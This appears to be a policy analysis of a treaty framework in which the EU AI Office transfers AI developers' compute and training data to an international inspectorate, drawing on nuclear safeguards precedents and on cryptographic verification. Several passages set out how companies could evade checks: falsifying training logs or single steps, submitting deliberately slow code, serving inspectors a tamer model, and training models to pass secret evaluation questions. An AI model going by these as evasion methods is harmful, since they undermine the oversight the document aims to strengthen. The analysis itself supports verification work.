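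The Commission would find it harder to join such exchanges because the AI Office can fine the companies concerned. A developer might let the British institute test an unreleased model but object if the institute shared the results with the Commission. *Looking ahead* (2025), a paper on cooperation between the AI Office and the institute, recommends that they use consistent channels for risk monitoring and incident reports but work separately where confidentiality requires it.

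*The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission's Henna Virkkunen has promised to keep seeking a wider agreement despite American resistance. If she succeeds, the drafters will have to decide on at least ten clauses.

### What to send, for what purpose and by when

The clause on the *duty to transmit* would specify whether the Commission "shall" or "may" send data. The medicines and Swiss texts both let the sender refuse. This discretion is useful if, for example, hackers have recently broken into the recipient's systems. But the Swiss text allows a refusal when a transfer would be incompatible with an authority's "important interests", which could include protecting a favoured national company. The "shall" in the Euratom agreement, INFCIRC/193, is a better model. The drafters could add one exception that lets the Commission suspend transfers for a fixed period after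 a serious security breach.

Companies would want a narrow *permitted purpose*, such as checking whether a declared run exceeded the limit, which would also make it easier to show a court that the transfer was necessary. But if the chip inventory pointed to a second, undeclared run, inspectors might be unable to act on it. A broader purpose, verifying compliance with the whole treaty, avoids that problem and can still exclude specific uses. For instance, the Swiss text forbids sanctions on individuals, and an AI agreement could protect engineers in the same way. The clause should also allow inspectors to use the data as evidence, so that a company could not invoke *Spanish Banks* against them.

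The drafters could write the *list of data* as either a closed annex or a general description such as "information relevant to training compute". A general description would still apply if companies changed how they train models, but companies could not tell which data might leave Brussels. Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Competition law cooperation agreement EU-Switzerland* (2012) raised this objection to the Swiss agreement, because companies in a preliminary Swiss investigation cannot see the file, so they cannot judge what the authority might send abroad. A closed annex is fairer, provided the parties can update it quickly. Article 218(7) TFEU lets the Council authorise the EU's negotiator to approve these updates by a simplified procedure.

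The annex also needs a start date. Wenger and Brogini (2021) report in *Companies should heed a new EU-Swiss agreement concerning cooperation over competition laws* that the Swiss authority said it would not transmit information obtained before the agreement took effect. A similar rule for AI would protect companies that answered the AI Office before they knew about the inspectorate. But it would also withhold from the inspectorate everything the Office has collected since August 2025, including records of models that might still be in use. Requiring companies to file a new declaration for each of those models would be a reasonable compromise.

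EU institutions can send *personal data*, such as the engineers' names in training logs, to an international organisation if the Commission has found its data protection adequate or if a binding agreement provides suitable safeguards. An administrative arrangement can also provide these safeguards, but the European Data Protection Supervisor must authorise it. Weak safeguards can block a treaty, as in 2017, when the Court of Justice ruled that the EU could not conclude an agreement with Canada on airline passengers' data as drafted. The simplest solution is to replace names with job titles before sending a file, and to release a name only when inspectors need to interview that person.

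*Deadlines* could be fixed, or the agreement could merely require the Commission to act "without undue delay". Officials would prefer the flexible wording because some files need careful reading. The original plans for the banking hub set a separate timetable for each type of data. Some figures were due weekly or monthly with a three-day lag, and others quarterly with a ten-week lag. If the example run began on the first day of a quarter, it would pass 10^26 FLOP on day 29 and end on day 90. A quarterly report with a ten-week lag would arrive around day 160. A weekly report with a three-day lag would arrive by about day 39, with seven weeks of training left. The agreement should therefore set a short deadline for simple figures and a longer one for documents such as safety reports.

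### Who may read the data and how long they may keep them

The clause on *recipients* could name the inspectorate as a whole or only designated members of its staff. The banking hub sends its reports to designated staff, which makes a leak easier to trace. But if the EU had to approve each name, it could reject inspectors because they were effective. A safer agreement would define the eligible posts and let the EU object only to a conflict of interest, such as recent work for a competitor.

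The clause must also specify whether the inspectorate's governing body may see company data. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes an Executive Council whose first members would be the United States and China, and acknowledges that verification could leak sensitive information. If such a council could read the files, a European company's secrets would go to the governments of the two countries with its strongest competitors. If the council saw only the inspectors' conclusions, it would have to trust them even when they might lead to sanctions. The council could receive conclusions by default and the supporting figures only when it considers an alleged breach.

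A *ban on further disclosure* becomes complicated when a court or parliament demands the files. The EU bodies in the medicines arrangement could promise only to rely in good faith on the exceptions in the EU's law on public access to documents, and to tell the FDA promptly about most such demands. The Swiss text requires each authority to oppose requests for disclosure, with exceptions for courts and for companies that need to defend themselves. An international organisation could promise more, because its founding treaty can make its archives immune from national courts.

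An absolute ban would go too far, however. Inspectors could not even announce that a company had exceeded the cap, since that finding would be based on protected data. The agreement should let the inspectorate publish its conclusion and the rule that the company broke, and require the EU's consent before it publishes anything else from the file. The company also needs to see the evidence against it, though not other companies' secrets.

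The *storage and deletion* clause would set either a fixed deletion date or a general duty to delete data that inspectors no longer need. SIFMA's *Strengthening Sensitive Data Sharing Practices Between Supervised Institutions and Financial Regulators*, from an American trade association, argues that the growing use of digital records increases the risks at regulators that hold many firms' data. The association has an interest in firms sending regulators less data, but an archive of every large developer's records would attract spies.

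A fixed deletion date is easier to check, but the general duty lets inspectors return to an old case. The parties could keep simple entries, such as "above 10^26 FLOP, 2027", for as long as the treaty lasts, and delete documents after five years unless an inquiry is open. The AI Office would have to keep its originals for the same period, so its duty to delete data would have to change.

### Audit, liability and termination

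Someone has to check that the inspectorate is keeping its promises. The banking supervisors assessed one another's rules before they shared anything, which takes few resources but gives little evidence of what happens five years later. Regular audits by the EU would reassure European companies more, but other members would then demand the same right, and each audit team would add to the number of people who might see the files. The members could instead appoint one independent auditor and all receive the results. The auditor should also examine the AI Office, because the inspectorate would rely on its summaries.

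*Liability* may be the hardest clause to agree on. Neither the medicines commitment nor the Swiss text provides for compensation to a company whose secrets are leaked. The Swiss text only requires the authority responsible to tell the other side and discuss how to limit the harm. International organisations are usually immune from lawsuits in national courts, so a company might sue the EU instead and then struggle to prove that the EU caused the leak.

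A capped fund, with an arbitrator to decide claims, is more realistic than full compensation for leaked secrets. Full compensation would give companies a reason to cooperate and the inspectorate a reason to be careful, but the stolen design of a leading model could be worth billions, and few states would join an organisation that might make them pay a share of that. The arbitrator would have to consider whether a secret had leaked from the company itself, since the inspectorate would rarely be the only place that held it.

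The *termination* clause would set the notice period. Under the Swiss text, either side can give written notice at any time, and the agreement ends six months after the other side receives it. A short period would reassure a government that feared its companies' data were unsafe, but it would also make cheating easier. If the EU could leave on 30 days' notice, it could give notice on the day the example run began. Its duty to report would then end one day after the run passed 10^26 FLOP, before the weekly report was due. A six-month notice period would cover the whole run and leave time for a final inspection.

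The duty of secrecy has to last longer than the duty to send data. The medicines arrangement, which partly replaced two older ones, provides that information protected under those arrangements stays protected. Without a similar rule, if a government left the AI agreement, the inspectorate could be free to publish everything it had already received.

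## Checking without handing over copies

A transfer agreement needs clauses on storage, deletion and leaks because the inspectorate would hold copies of company data. Inspectors who examine the data at the company or the regional regulator take away much less of it. Nuclear inspectors have worked this way for decades. Some proposals for AI would also let an inspectorate test a company's claim without reading the records behind it.

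### Sensitive designs and managed access

Article 8(c) of the 1973 IAEA agreement lets the most sensitive nuclear plant designs stay at the Commission. In return, the Commission must keep them "readily available for further examination". An inspector who finds an unexpected pipe two years later can therefore look at the drawing again.

Article 8(c) covers only designs, so the monthly accounts still go to Vienna. Under an AI agreement, short declarations could similarly go to the inspectorate, while descriptions of a company's model-training methods stay in Brussels.

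*Managed access* means arranging a site inspection so that inspectors can answer their question while unrelated secrets stay hidden, for example by covering a machine or switching off a screen. Article 7 of the IAEA's Additional Protocol with the EU states lets a government request it to stop the spread of information that could help someone build nuclear weapons, to meet safety or physical-security requirements, or to protect commercially sensitive information. The arrangements must still let the IAEA do what is necessary for "credible assurance" that the site contains no undeclared nuclear material or activities. Article 7 gives the right to the state, so a company that wants managed access has to ask its government.

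The negotiators argued mostly about the list of reasons. Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck (2010) report in *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* that Germany wanted to include classified information, but the Netherlands objected that a state could then classify whatever it wanted. The committee left out both classified information and a broad exception for national security.

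Rosenthal and colleagues conclude that the state decides which items are commercially sensitive, while the IAEA decides which activities are necessary. Greece wanted the text to state the agency's role. The chairman thought this unnecessary because everyone already understood it, so the point appears only in the meeting records. An AI agreement should state the inspectorate's role in its text, since a company's lawyers are unlikely to accept an understanding that isn't written there.

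The IAEA normally gives at least 24 hours' notice before access, but two hours can be enough if inspectors are already on the site for another inspection. Rosenthal and colleagues found nothing in the negotiating record about how the state and the IAEA should agree on managed access that quickly. Article 7 partly helps by letting a state name in advance the places where it may want managed access. A data centre operator could likewise name rooms, screens and types of file in advance.

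### Unannounced visits to centrifuge halls

A gas centrifuge is a fast-spinning cylinder that separates the lighter uranium-235 from the heavier uranium-238. Plants connect centrifuges in *cascades*, which enrich the uranium step by step. The equipment that makes fuel for power stations can also make highly enriched uranium, which contains more than 20% uranium-235 and can be used in weapons. Inspectors therefore wanted to enter the cascade halls to check whether anyone had rearranged the pipes. Operators feared that letting inspectors see the centrifuges up close could help a competitor or a government that wanted a bomb.

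Walker (2017), in *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project*, reports that disagreements over access delayed a common inspection method for more than a decade. The project began in November 1980 and brought together the United States, the United Kingdom, West Germany, the Netherlands, Japan and Australia, along with inspectors from the IAEA and Euratom. The British, Germans and Dutch developed centrifuges jointly but struggled to agree on inspections. By late 1981 the British and German governments feared the Dutch would settle terms for the plant at Almelo by themselves. Even so, Walker thinks the joint result was probably better than what the Dutch would have negotiated alone.

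The project concluded on 4 February 1983. Menzel, in *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants*, a report based on the project's own text, calls the chosen method limited-frequency unannounced access. Inspectors could ask to enter a cascade hall a limited number of times, at random, and the operator had to let them in within two hours. According to Laughter (2007), in *Profile of World Uranium Enrichment Programs*, the participants thought two hours gave operators enough time to protect proprietary information but not to remove all evidence of illicit activity.

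Once inside, inspectors could look at the hall and measure the enrichment of the gas in the pipes. The measurement was a "go/no-go" test to verify that the enrichment was below 20%, according to *Gamma techniques for IAEA (International Atomic Energy Agency) safeguards at centrifuge enrichment cascades*. Inspectors did not need the exact figure or a view inside a centrifuge.

At Capenhurst in England, the operator later allowed instruments that work continuously. They send a simple message to Vienna each day, confirming that the system works and that the enrichment is within the declared limits. If a message indicates anything else, the IAEA must send an inspector. The portable test was less successful at Gronau in Germany, where Laughter reports that low gas pressure, narrow pipes, uranium deposits and the short time in the hall made it difficult.

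With limited access, the project concentrated on detecting highly enriched uranium, and its methods were not designed to find undeclared uranium that an operator fed into the plant to make extra reactor fuel. The IAEA later added environmental sampling, in which inspectors collect traces of material for analysis. In Australia, samples from the buildings of an old centrifuge programme revealed the average and maximum enrichment the programme had achieved, even though workers had cleaned and repeatedly repainted the buildings over ten years.

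Inspectors who visit infrequently can also detect cheating too late. In *Timely Verification at Large-scale Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants*, Goldston, Walker and Glaser (2016) modelled a large modern plant with eight units. If the operator rearranged one unit and had ten days' production of reactor-grade uranium in stock, the plant could make 17 "significant quantities" of weapons-grade uranium a month. A significant quantity is the IAEA's rough measure of the material needed for one bomb.

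Goldston and colleagues recommend adding unattended instruments so that the IAEA would know when a visit was urgent. But they point out that an operator could get around several of these instruments by reporting that a unit was off for maintenance. A company hiding a training run could make the same claim about thousands of AI chips.

### Covered centrifuges at Resende

In 2004 Brazil and the IAEA disagreed over a new enrichment plant at Resende, near Rio de Janeiro. Arms Control Today's *Brazil, IAEA Reach Inspection Agreement* (2005) reports that Brazil considered its centrifuges novel technology that needed protection from competitors, while the IAEA wanted to see more of them to be sure nobody was diverting nuclear material to a weapons programme.

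Squassoni and Fite report in *Brazil as Litmus Test* that Brazil valued a design with two magnetic bearings instead of one, and worried that two hours would be too short to cover the sensitive parts. Brazil therefore wanted to keep the equipment covered.

When inspectors arrived in April 2004, Brazil did not let them see many of the centrifuge components. According to Arms Control Today, they could only stay near the plant and monitor uranium arriving and leaving. On 19 October, Brazil let them see the pipes and valves but kept other components behind panels. A third visit followed from 16 to 18 November. The Los Angeles Times article *Brazil, IAEA Reportedly Reach Pact* quotes an IAEA spokeswoman as saying the agency was still assessing how to inspect the plant, although a European diplomat thought a deal was very close.

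The compromise came in late 2004. Laughter describes its main terms:

- Inspectors had limited visual access to the cascades but could not take any visual information away.
- They could compare what they saw with a set of verified photographs, which the operator kept under an IAEA seal.
- They had full access to the stations where uranium enters and leaves the cascades, and could take environmental samples inside the hall.
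- They could not take enrichment measurements inside the hall.
- Brazil could cover the bearings in the first of the plant's four modules, but would have to redesign the casings for the full plant.

The photographs are the most useful idea for AI. Inspectors could detect a new pipe by comparing the hall with an old picture they never owned. Because the picture was sealed, they did not have to trust the operator to leave it unchanged.

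Some assurance was still lost. Iran Watch's *Brazil's Nuclear Puzzle* argues that a screen could hide a connection to a secret supply of uranium. Suppose a cascade could make 10 kg of enriched uranium a day. The operator could declare 8 kg, make the other 2 kg from the secret supply, and let inspectors believe that the machines were inefficient. An AI company could do the same by declaring 40% utilisation while achieving 60%.

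The objection is strongest against the extensive screens Brazil first wanted. The sealed photographs and samples made it riskier to hide a pipe. Squassoni and Fite report that the plan also added surveillance where uranium enters and leaves the cascades, and IAEA officials were reportedly confident this was adequate. But inspectors who cannot see a machine properly have to rely more on the operator's account of how well it works.

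### Reading rooms, supervised queries and training logs

The simplest AI equivalent of Article 8(c) is a secure reading room at the AI Office. Inspectors would leave their phones outside and read safety reports or exact parameter counts on a computer with no internet connection. Officials would check the inspectors' notes. The inspectors might take away only a form recording that the estimates of training compute based on hardware and on parameter count agree within 20%.

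A reading room protects large secrets much better than small ones. An inspector could not memorise the example model's weights, which would take up 3.4 terabytes (1.7 trillion parameters at two bytes each), but could easily remember that utilisation was 40%. For a secret that short, an instrument that gives only a go/no-go answer is safer than even a well-secured reading room.

The inspectorate would also have to trust the AI Office to show it the complete file. Random requests for original documents from the company would help. A right to return to the file, as in Article 8(c), would also help, because an inspector may understand why a page matters only after visiting the data centre.

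Inspectors could check claims about what a model can do by questioning it while the company and the AI Office watched. If the treaty required models to refuse certain requests for help with weapons, for example, inspectors could make such requests and see the answers while the weights stayed on the company's computer. The number of questions should be limited, because a competitor with enough answers could train an imitation. Inspectors would also need to keep the questions secret, since a company that knew them could train its next model to pass.

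The company might also connect the inspectors to a tamer model than the one its customers use, and then even a perfectly secure test would be of little use. Scher and Thiergart count confirming that evaluators have the correct model among the main difficulties, along with protecting both sides' secrets and designing tests that work.

Training logs could stay on the company's machines. Inspectors would pick days at random, and staff would open the logs for those days, hiding code and training text but showing the time, the number of chips in use and the speed. Inspectors would see the utilisation without the figures entering the inspectorate's files. But a program can generate a convincing false log in minutes, so inspectors should check the logged dates against electricity meter readings and cloud invoices, which are harder for the company to alter.

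The two-hour rule for centrifuge halls would work for some of these checks. Inspectors could count chips on a surprise visit, because nobody can remove 100,000 of them from a building in two hours. But they would struggle to find out what the chips were doing, because an operator can stop a program in seconds and delete its records soon afterwards. Inspectors would need evidence that the company put in place before the visit and can no longer alter, like the photographs at Resende.

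Most of this needs no new technology. Scher and Thiergart think physical inspections could begin immediately if governments allowed them, and that more access can often substitute for technical methods that are not ready. The disadvantage is that people see things. The technical methods would reduce what inspectors see, but each requires them to trust something else:

| Method | What the inspectorate learns | What stays hidden | What it must trust | State of development |
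|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Whether a record has changed since a certain date | The record | The mathematics of the fingerprint | Ordinary software |
| Recomputation | Whether selected training steps are genuine | Weights, code and data, if the facility is secure | The facility and everyone who built it | Needs trusted facilities and better defences against fakes |
| Hardware attestation | Whether approved software ran on a genuine chip | Weights and data | The chip's maker and its resistance to tampering | On sale, but doubtful against a determined state |
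| Zero-knowledge proof | Whether a precise claim about a committed record is true | Everything else in the record | The mathematics and the software | Practical for simple numerical claims, too costly for a large training run |

### Commitments to training records

A *cryptographic commitment* lets the holder of a record commit to its exact contents without revealing them. The usual tool is a *hash function*, which turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, typically 32 bytes long. Changing a single character in the file changes the fingerprint completely, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same fingerprint.

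A company would use it like this:

1. During training, it records the state of the model at regular intervals. Such a snapshot is a *checkpoint*.
2. It computes fingerprints of the checkpoint, the code and the next portion of training data.
3. It sends the fingerprints to the inspectorate immediately and keeps the files.
4. If inspectors later ask to examine a file, they compute its fingerprint again and compare it with the one they received.

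Short records need an extra precaution. If a company committed to a utilisation figure in whole percentages, an inspector could compute the fingerprint of every possible figure and see which one matched. The company therefore adds a long random number to the record before fingerprinting it, and reveals the number only when inspectors open the commitment.

The example run processed 30 trillion tokens. If each training step used 30 million tokens, the run had a million steps, each lasting about 7.8 seconds. One fingerprint per step would total only 32 megabytes. Commitments therefore need little storage, and companies could start making them before any treaty existed.

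The fingerprint shows only that the company has not changed the record since committing to it, and the record could have been false from the start.

### Recomputing random steps

Inspectors can check whether the record is true by repeating part of the training. They start from one committed checkpoint, run the committed code on the committed data, and see whether they get the next checkpoint. Scher and Thiergart suggest doing this in a data centre that all parties trust not to leak the company's secrets. The facility would report only whether each step matched, so the weights and data would never reach the inspectorate's own computers.

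The company must commit to every step before anyone chooses which steps to check. The choice must be random, and neither side should control it. For example, the company and the inspectorate could each commit to a secret number, reveal both numbers, and use their sum to seed a random-number generator. The 1973 IAEA agreement already lists random sampling as a way to keep nuclear inspections affordable.

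Suppose that 1% of the steps are false. One random check has a 99% chance of landing on a genuine step. The chance that 300 checks all land on genuine steps is 0.99^300, or about 4.9%, so the chance of finding at least one false step is

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%.

The number of checks needed depends on the share of false steps and hardly at all on the length of the run, which makes sampling attractive for large runs. Each step of the example run took 216 chip-hours, so rerunning 300 steps would take 64,800 chip-hours. A trusted facility with 1,000 similar chips could finish in less than three days, whereas the original run took 90 days on 100,000 chips.

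Storage is a bigger problem. A checkpoint from which training can resume might need 12 bytes per parameter, or about 20 terabytes for the example model. Saving one after every step would take 20 million terabytes. The company could instead save every hundredth checkpoint, about 200,000 terabytes in total, and keep only fingerprints of the others. If inspectors chose step 512,345, the company would load the checkpoint from step 512,300 and repeat 45 steps to recreate the state they needed. Doing this for 300 random steps would occupy its whole cluster for about 32 hours.

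Comparing fingerprints only works if the same calculation gives exactly the same result every time, which is not guaranteed on AI chips. The chips round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit, and even a tiny difference produces an entirely different fingerprint. Engineers can force the chips to use a fixed order, which usually slows them down, or inspectors can accept results that are merely close, which leaves some room for cheating.

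The 95% figure also depends on 1% of the steps being false. If the share is 0.1%, 300 checks find a false step only 26% of the time, and reaching 95% takes about 3,000 checks. A company that wanted to cheat could falsify just one step in a million by secretly training a better model on other chips and substituting it for the declared one at step 500,001. In that case, 300 random checks would have a 0.03% chance of finding the false step.

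Inspectors should therefore choose some steps deliberately. A substituted model would probably differ from its predecessor far more than one training step can explain, so the trusted facility could compare the saved checkpoints and examine the largest changes. Inspectors should also check the initial model, because a company could hide months of earlier work by presenting a partly trained model as a new one.

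Even if a recomputed step matches the reported result, it might be misleading. In July 2025, Baker and colleagues listed detecting code and data designed to fool partial recomputation as an open research problem, along with building small computing clusters that both sides can physically secure. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order". The United States and China, for example, would have to agree on who supplied the chips, who wrote the software and who guarded the facility.

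### Hardware attestation

With *attestation*, the company's own hardware produces the evidence. The manufacturer puts a secret signing key inside each chip. When the chip starts a program, it computes the program's fingerprint and signs it with the key. The inspectorate checks the signature against the manufacturer's public records and compares the fingerprint with that of the approved program. It then knows that a genuine chip loaded the approved program, without seeing the data the program processed.

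Some AI chips combine this with a *trusted execution environment*, a protected area that shields code and data from the computer's owner. Nvidia sells the feature as Confidential Computing. Scher and Thiergart suggest using it for model evaluations. The company would load its model, the inspectors would load their questions, and only a program both had approved could run. Neither side would see the other's secret, which supervised queries do not ensure. A fingerprint of the weights could also show that the tested model was the one customers use.

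The inspectorate would have to trust the chip's manufacturer, which may be difficult for a government that regards the manufacturer's home country as a rival. Someone who extracted a signing key could also produce false statements that looked genuine. Scher and Thiergart warned in November 2024 that existing chips might not withstand a well-resourced state. Baker and colleagues consider security features built into chips potentially the most transparent way to check how the chips are used, but add that insecure chips might need replacing. Replacing 100,000 chips at one site would be very expensive.

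Separate devices might avoid some of the replacements. Scher and Thiergart describe a secure processor that sits beside each AI chip, takes snapshots of its memory and compares them with the declared workload. They thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Baker and colleagues also propose devices that intercept the data passing between chips. Both sides could inspect the design of these devices, but the strongest versions would still need new hardware around the chips.

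Attestation also covers only the chips that take part. Signed statements from 90,000 chips provide no information about another 10,000 in the next room, so inspectors would still have to count the chips.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing why. Suppose Anna wants to prove to a colour-blind friend that two otherwise identical balls have different colours. The friend hides them behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. Anna says whether he swapped them, and they repeat this 20 times. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and her chance of being right every time would be less than one in a million. After 20 correct answers the friend is convinced, but he still doesn't know which ball is which colour.

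Cryptography offers a similar check. A company could make a cryptographic commitment to its exact training compute, then prove that the hidden number lies between 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP. Such *range proofs* are practical on an ordinary computer. They would let the inspectorate verify that the company had chosen the right band, and even the AI Office would not need the exact figure. But the proof covers only the number in the commitment, so a company could commit to a false number within the band it reported and still produce a valid proof.

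A more ambitious proof would show that each checkpoint follows from the one before it, given the committed code and data. It would provide the same evidence as recomputation but would not require a trusted facility, and nobody outside the company would handle the weights, even briefly.

The obstacle is that producing such a proof can take thousands of times as much computing as the original calculation. At a factor of 1,000, the example site would need about 246 years to prove its entire 90-day run. Proving only 300 random steps would take about 65 million chip-hours, or 30% of the chip time the company used to train the model. Checking a proof takes much less computing than producing it, so the company would have to do nearly all of the work.

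Zero-knowledge proofs are therefore more useful for short calculations on figures that inspectors have verified in another way. For example, sealed meters could digitally sign a data centre's hourly power readings. The company could then prove that the yearly total was below a limit without showing the inspectorate the readings, which would reveal its daily pattern of work. The inspectorate would still have to trust the meters.

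### Why these checks miss an undeclared run

All these methods start from something the company has declared. An undeclared run has no fingerprints or steps on the list, so inspectors cannot select one of its steps, however many checks they make. The 95% in the sampling calculation is therefore the chance of catching false steps in a declared run, not the chance of catching a company that breaks the treaty.

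Recomputation can still help inspectors check the chips at a known site. If the company declared 40% utilisation but the same code reached 60% in the trusted facility, the declared work would have needed only two thirds of the chips' time, and inspectors could ask what the chips did in the remaining third. A third of their time would be enough for the secret run in the earlier example, which exceeded the treaty's reporting threshold.

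A company that expected this test could submit deliberately slow code. Inspectors would then need to know how fast the training could have been, and Baker and colleagues list estimating the best achievable utilisation as another open problem. They also propose sensors that measure a data centre's power use, but telling computations apart this way is difficult. Scher and Thiergart think this might become feasible if inspectors had temporary access to the code.

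Another option is to make an undeclared training run impractical. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing chips into groups, perhaps of 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The company could still use the chips to answer customers' questions, which requires little data to move between groups, but could not efficiently combine them for a large training run. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing the company's code. The restriction would suit a data centre that only serves customers, but not one where the company is allowed to train.

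None of this works at a data centre that inspectors do not know about. Baker and colleagues would look for hidden sites partly through whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence services. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need little preparation compared with new chips, but their success depends on how many people know about the secret run and how loyal they are. An engineer could tell the inspectorate where an undeclared cluster is, but inspectors would still need the right to go there.

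## Preventing companies, states and the regional regulator from blocking the flow

Inspectors can have a legal right to data and still not get them in time. On its way from an AI company to an inspectorate, a file would meet at least eight *veto points*, or steps at which someone could block it:

| Who can block | How |
|---|---|
| Company | Claims that the data are secret; sues if the Commission disagrees |
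| State | Fails to ratify the agreement; rejects inspectors; withholds consent for a site or file |
| Regional regulator | Leaves information out; sends it late; controls what inspectors see on a visit |

Nuclear operators in Europe can make little use of the options in the first row, because they must report directly to the Commission and cannot refuse onward transfer. AI companies are better able to use them.

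### Companies: secrecy claims and lawsuits

In the 1980s the firm ECS complained to the Commission about the chemical company AKZO. The Commission obtained documents from AKZO's offices and gave ECS some that AKZO had marked as confidential. According to Stuart in *Akzo Chemie BV and Akzo Chemie UK Ltd. v. Commission*, the Commission told AKZO that it had done so four days later. AKZO could still go to court, but a ruling could not undo the disclosure because ECS had already read the documents.

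The Court of Justice ruled in 1986, in case 53/85, that the Commission must follow what lawyers now call the AKZO procedure:

1. It hears the company and decides whether the document contains business secrets.
2. If it still wants to disclose the document, it adopts a decision, gives its reasons and notifies the company.
3. It gives the company a chance to go to court before it discloses anything.

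The procedure would probably still bind the Commission if the recipient were an inspectorate, a public body, rather than a private complainant like ECS. The European Court of Justice extended the procedure to government recipients in *Samenwerkende Elektriciteits-Produktiebedrijven (SEP) NV v Commission of the European Communities* (1994). SEP, a Dutch electricity company, bought its gas from Gasunie, a near-monopoly half-owned by the Dutch state. In 1989 SEP signed a contract with a rival supplier, Norway's Statoil. The Commission demanded a copy for a competition investigation. SEP refused because the Commission might forward it to the Dutch economics ministry, which approved Gasunie's sales policy.

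The lower court thought that secrecy rules protected SEP well enough. The Court of Justice disagreed, because officials who had read Statoil's terms could not be expected to disregard them when they decided Gasunie's policy. SEP still lost, because giving the contract to the Commission did not mean that the Commission could pass it on. To pass it on over SEP's objection, the Commission would have needed a separate, reasoned decision that SEP could challenge. An AI company could likewise argue that inspectors who might return to a government with its own AI developers could not be expected to disregard what they had read.

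The Commission could also be sued for permitting someone else to forward the file. In *Postbank NV v Commission of the European Communities* (1996), the Court of First Instance accepted a challenge to such a permission.

If the company objects but does not sue, the process would take perhaps a month. In the AI Office's own proceedings, the procedural rules give a company a week to object and another week after the decision. Officials also need time to write the decision.

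A lawsuit takes much longer. SEP went to court on 26 September 1990 and received the first judgment 442 days later and the final one after 1,331 days, more than three and a half years. In a later dispute, Akzo Nobel and Evonik Degussa challenged the Commission's plan to publish a fuller version of a cartel decision. The court registered Akzo Nobel's case in 2012 and dismissed both companies' objections in January 2015, and Evonik then appealed, according to *Publication of a detailed non confidential version of a cartel decision* by Cartel Damage Claims, which had intervened on the Commission's side.

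A company can delay a transfer by more than a year even if it loses every ruling. A lawsuit does not automatically suspend a decision, so the company must also ask for an interim order. The judge refused SEP's request for one, but SEP appealed and withdrew its appeals only after the Commission promised not to send the contract to any member state before the first judgment.

Much of this delay comes from deciding about each document separately. In SEP's case, the Court noted that the law let the Commission choose which documents were important enough to forward. A treaty that listed the exact fields would leave the Commission less choice, and companies could argue once, before anyone used the form, about whether a compute range is a business secret. A company could still invoke the general principle that protects business secrets, but it would have to explain why its own range was unusually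 sensitive.

Euratom law also shows that a court can act much faster. If someone opposes a Commission inspection, Article 81 of the Euratom Treaty requires the Commission to ask the President of the Court of Justice for an order to carry it out, and the President must rule within three days. If delay would be dangerous, the Commission can issue the order itself and seek the President's approval afterwards.

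Ordering a transfer first and seeking approval later would be a bad rule, because a judge who disagreed could not make the data secret again. Euratom's three-day limit is more useful. A judge could assess a one-page form in that time, but probably not several thousand pages of training logs, which would need a longer limit. The company should preserve the disputed records in the meantime. Euratom's limit is set by a founding treaty, however, and an ordinary transfer agreement might not be able to impose one on the EU's courts.

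### States: ratification, inspectors and consent

A state can block an agreement before any data move by not ratifying it. Article 17 of the IAEA's *1998 Protocol Additional to the Agreement between the Republic of Austria* (1998) allowed the protocol to enter into force only after Euratom and all 13 signatory states had notified the agency. That took until 2004, more than five and a half years after they signed.

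Needing everyone's approval makes delay likely even if nobody is hostile. If each of the 14 parties independently had a 90% chance of approving within two years, the chance that all of them would do so is 0.9^14, or about 23%. For an AI agreement that the EU and its 27 members all had to ratify, the chance would be 0.9^28, or about 5%.

Article 17 also let the parties declare that they would apply the protocol provisionally. An AI agreement could do the same, or enter into force once a certain number of states had ratified. Under the second option, a company could move its training to a country that had not ratified. The drafters could reduce this risk by requiring ratification by the states that host most of the large data centres, but any one of those states could then stop the agreement from entering into force.

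A state that has ratified may still object to individual inspectors. Article 9 of the 1973 IAEA agreement requires the agency to get the Commission's and the states' consent to each inspector's appointment. If the Commission objects, the agency must propose someone else. If repeated refusals would impede inspections, the Director General refers the matter to the Board of Governors, which can take "appropriate action". Referral makes obstruction visible, but Article 9 sets no deadline and does not define how many refusals count as repeated.

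The Additional Protocol has a better rule. Once the Board approves an inspector, the agency notifies the Commission and the states, and the inspector counts as accepted unless the Commission objects within three months. A state's objection does not prevent acceptance. States must then issue any visa within a month of a request, and the visa must allow multiple entries for at least a year.

Even these deadlines are long for AI. An inspector might wait over four months (a week for the letter to arrive, three months for an objection and a month for the visa), while the example training run takes 90 days. The inspectorate would therefore need a pool of inspectors who had already been accepted and had visas before a company started training.

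States can also make a right so awkward that inspectors rarely use it. Article 73 of the 1973 agreement lets the IAEA carry out *special inspections*, which give it access to information or places that routine inspections do not cover. According to Mildenstein's article for the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, member states vehemently resisted this broad power, and the agency has rarely used it. Requesting a special inspection looks like an accusation. Random visits cause less offence because everyone gets them, so an AI agreement should rely on them for most of its access.

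Some information may concern a state's own defence, and the 1973 agreement handles this well. A state may withdraw nuclear material from safeguards for a permitted military use, but it has to tell the IAEA. They then agree, as far as possible, on the period or circumstances of the exemption. The IAEA must know the total quantity and composition of the exempt material, but it receives no classified details of the military activity.

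An AI agreement could let a government withdraw 10,000 of the example site's 100,000 chips for defence work on similar terms. Even at 60% utilisation, those chips would need 193 days to perform 10^26 FLOP. If the exemption lasted 90 days, the inspectorate would know that those chips alone could not complete a reportable run in that time, even if it did not know what the military used them for.

Originator control would give states a much broader veto. Scher and colleagues point to it as a possible model for protecting information about AI researchers, and note that it can stop an agency from sharing information even with an oversight body. That restriction is reasonable for an intelligence tip whose source might be in danger. If it applied to a company's compute range, a state could block the transfer of information that the treaty already required the EU to send.

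### The regional regulator: observing instead of inspecting

To avoid duplicate inspections, Article 14 of the Protocol to the 1973 agreement provides that the IAEA and the Commission inspect at the same time, and that IAEA inspectors do their job by watching the Commission's inspectors whenever that is enough. The Commission plans the general schedule with the IAEA's cooperation, and both normally take samples from the same randomly selected batches.

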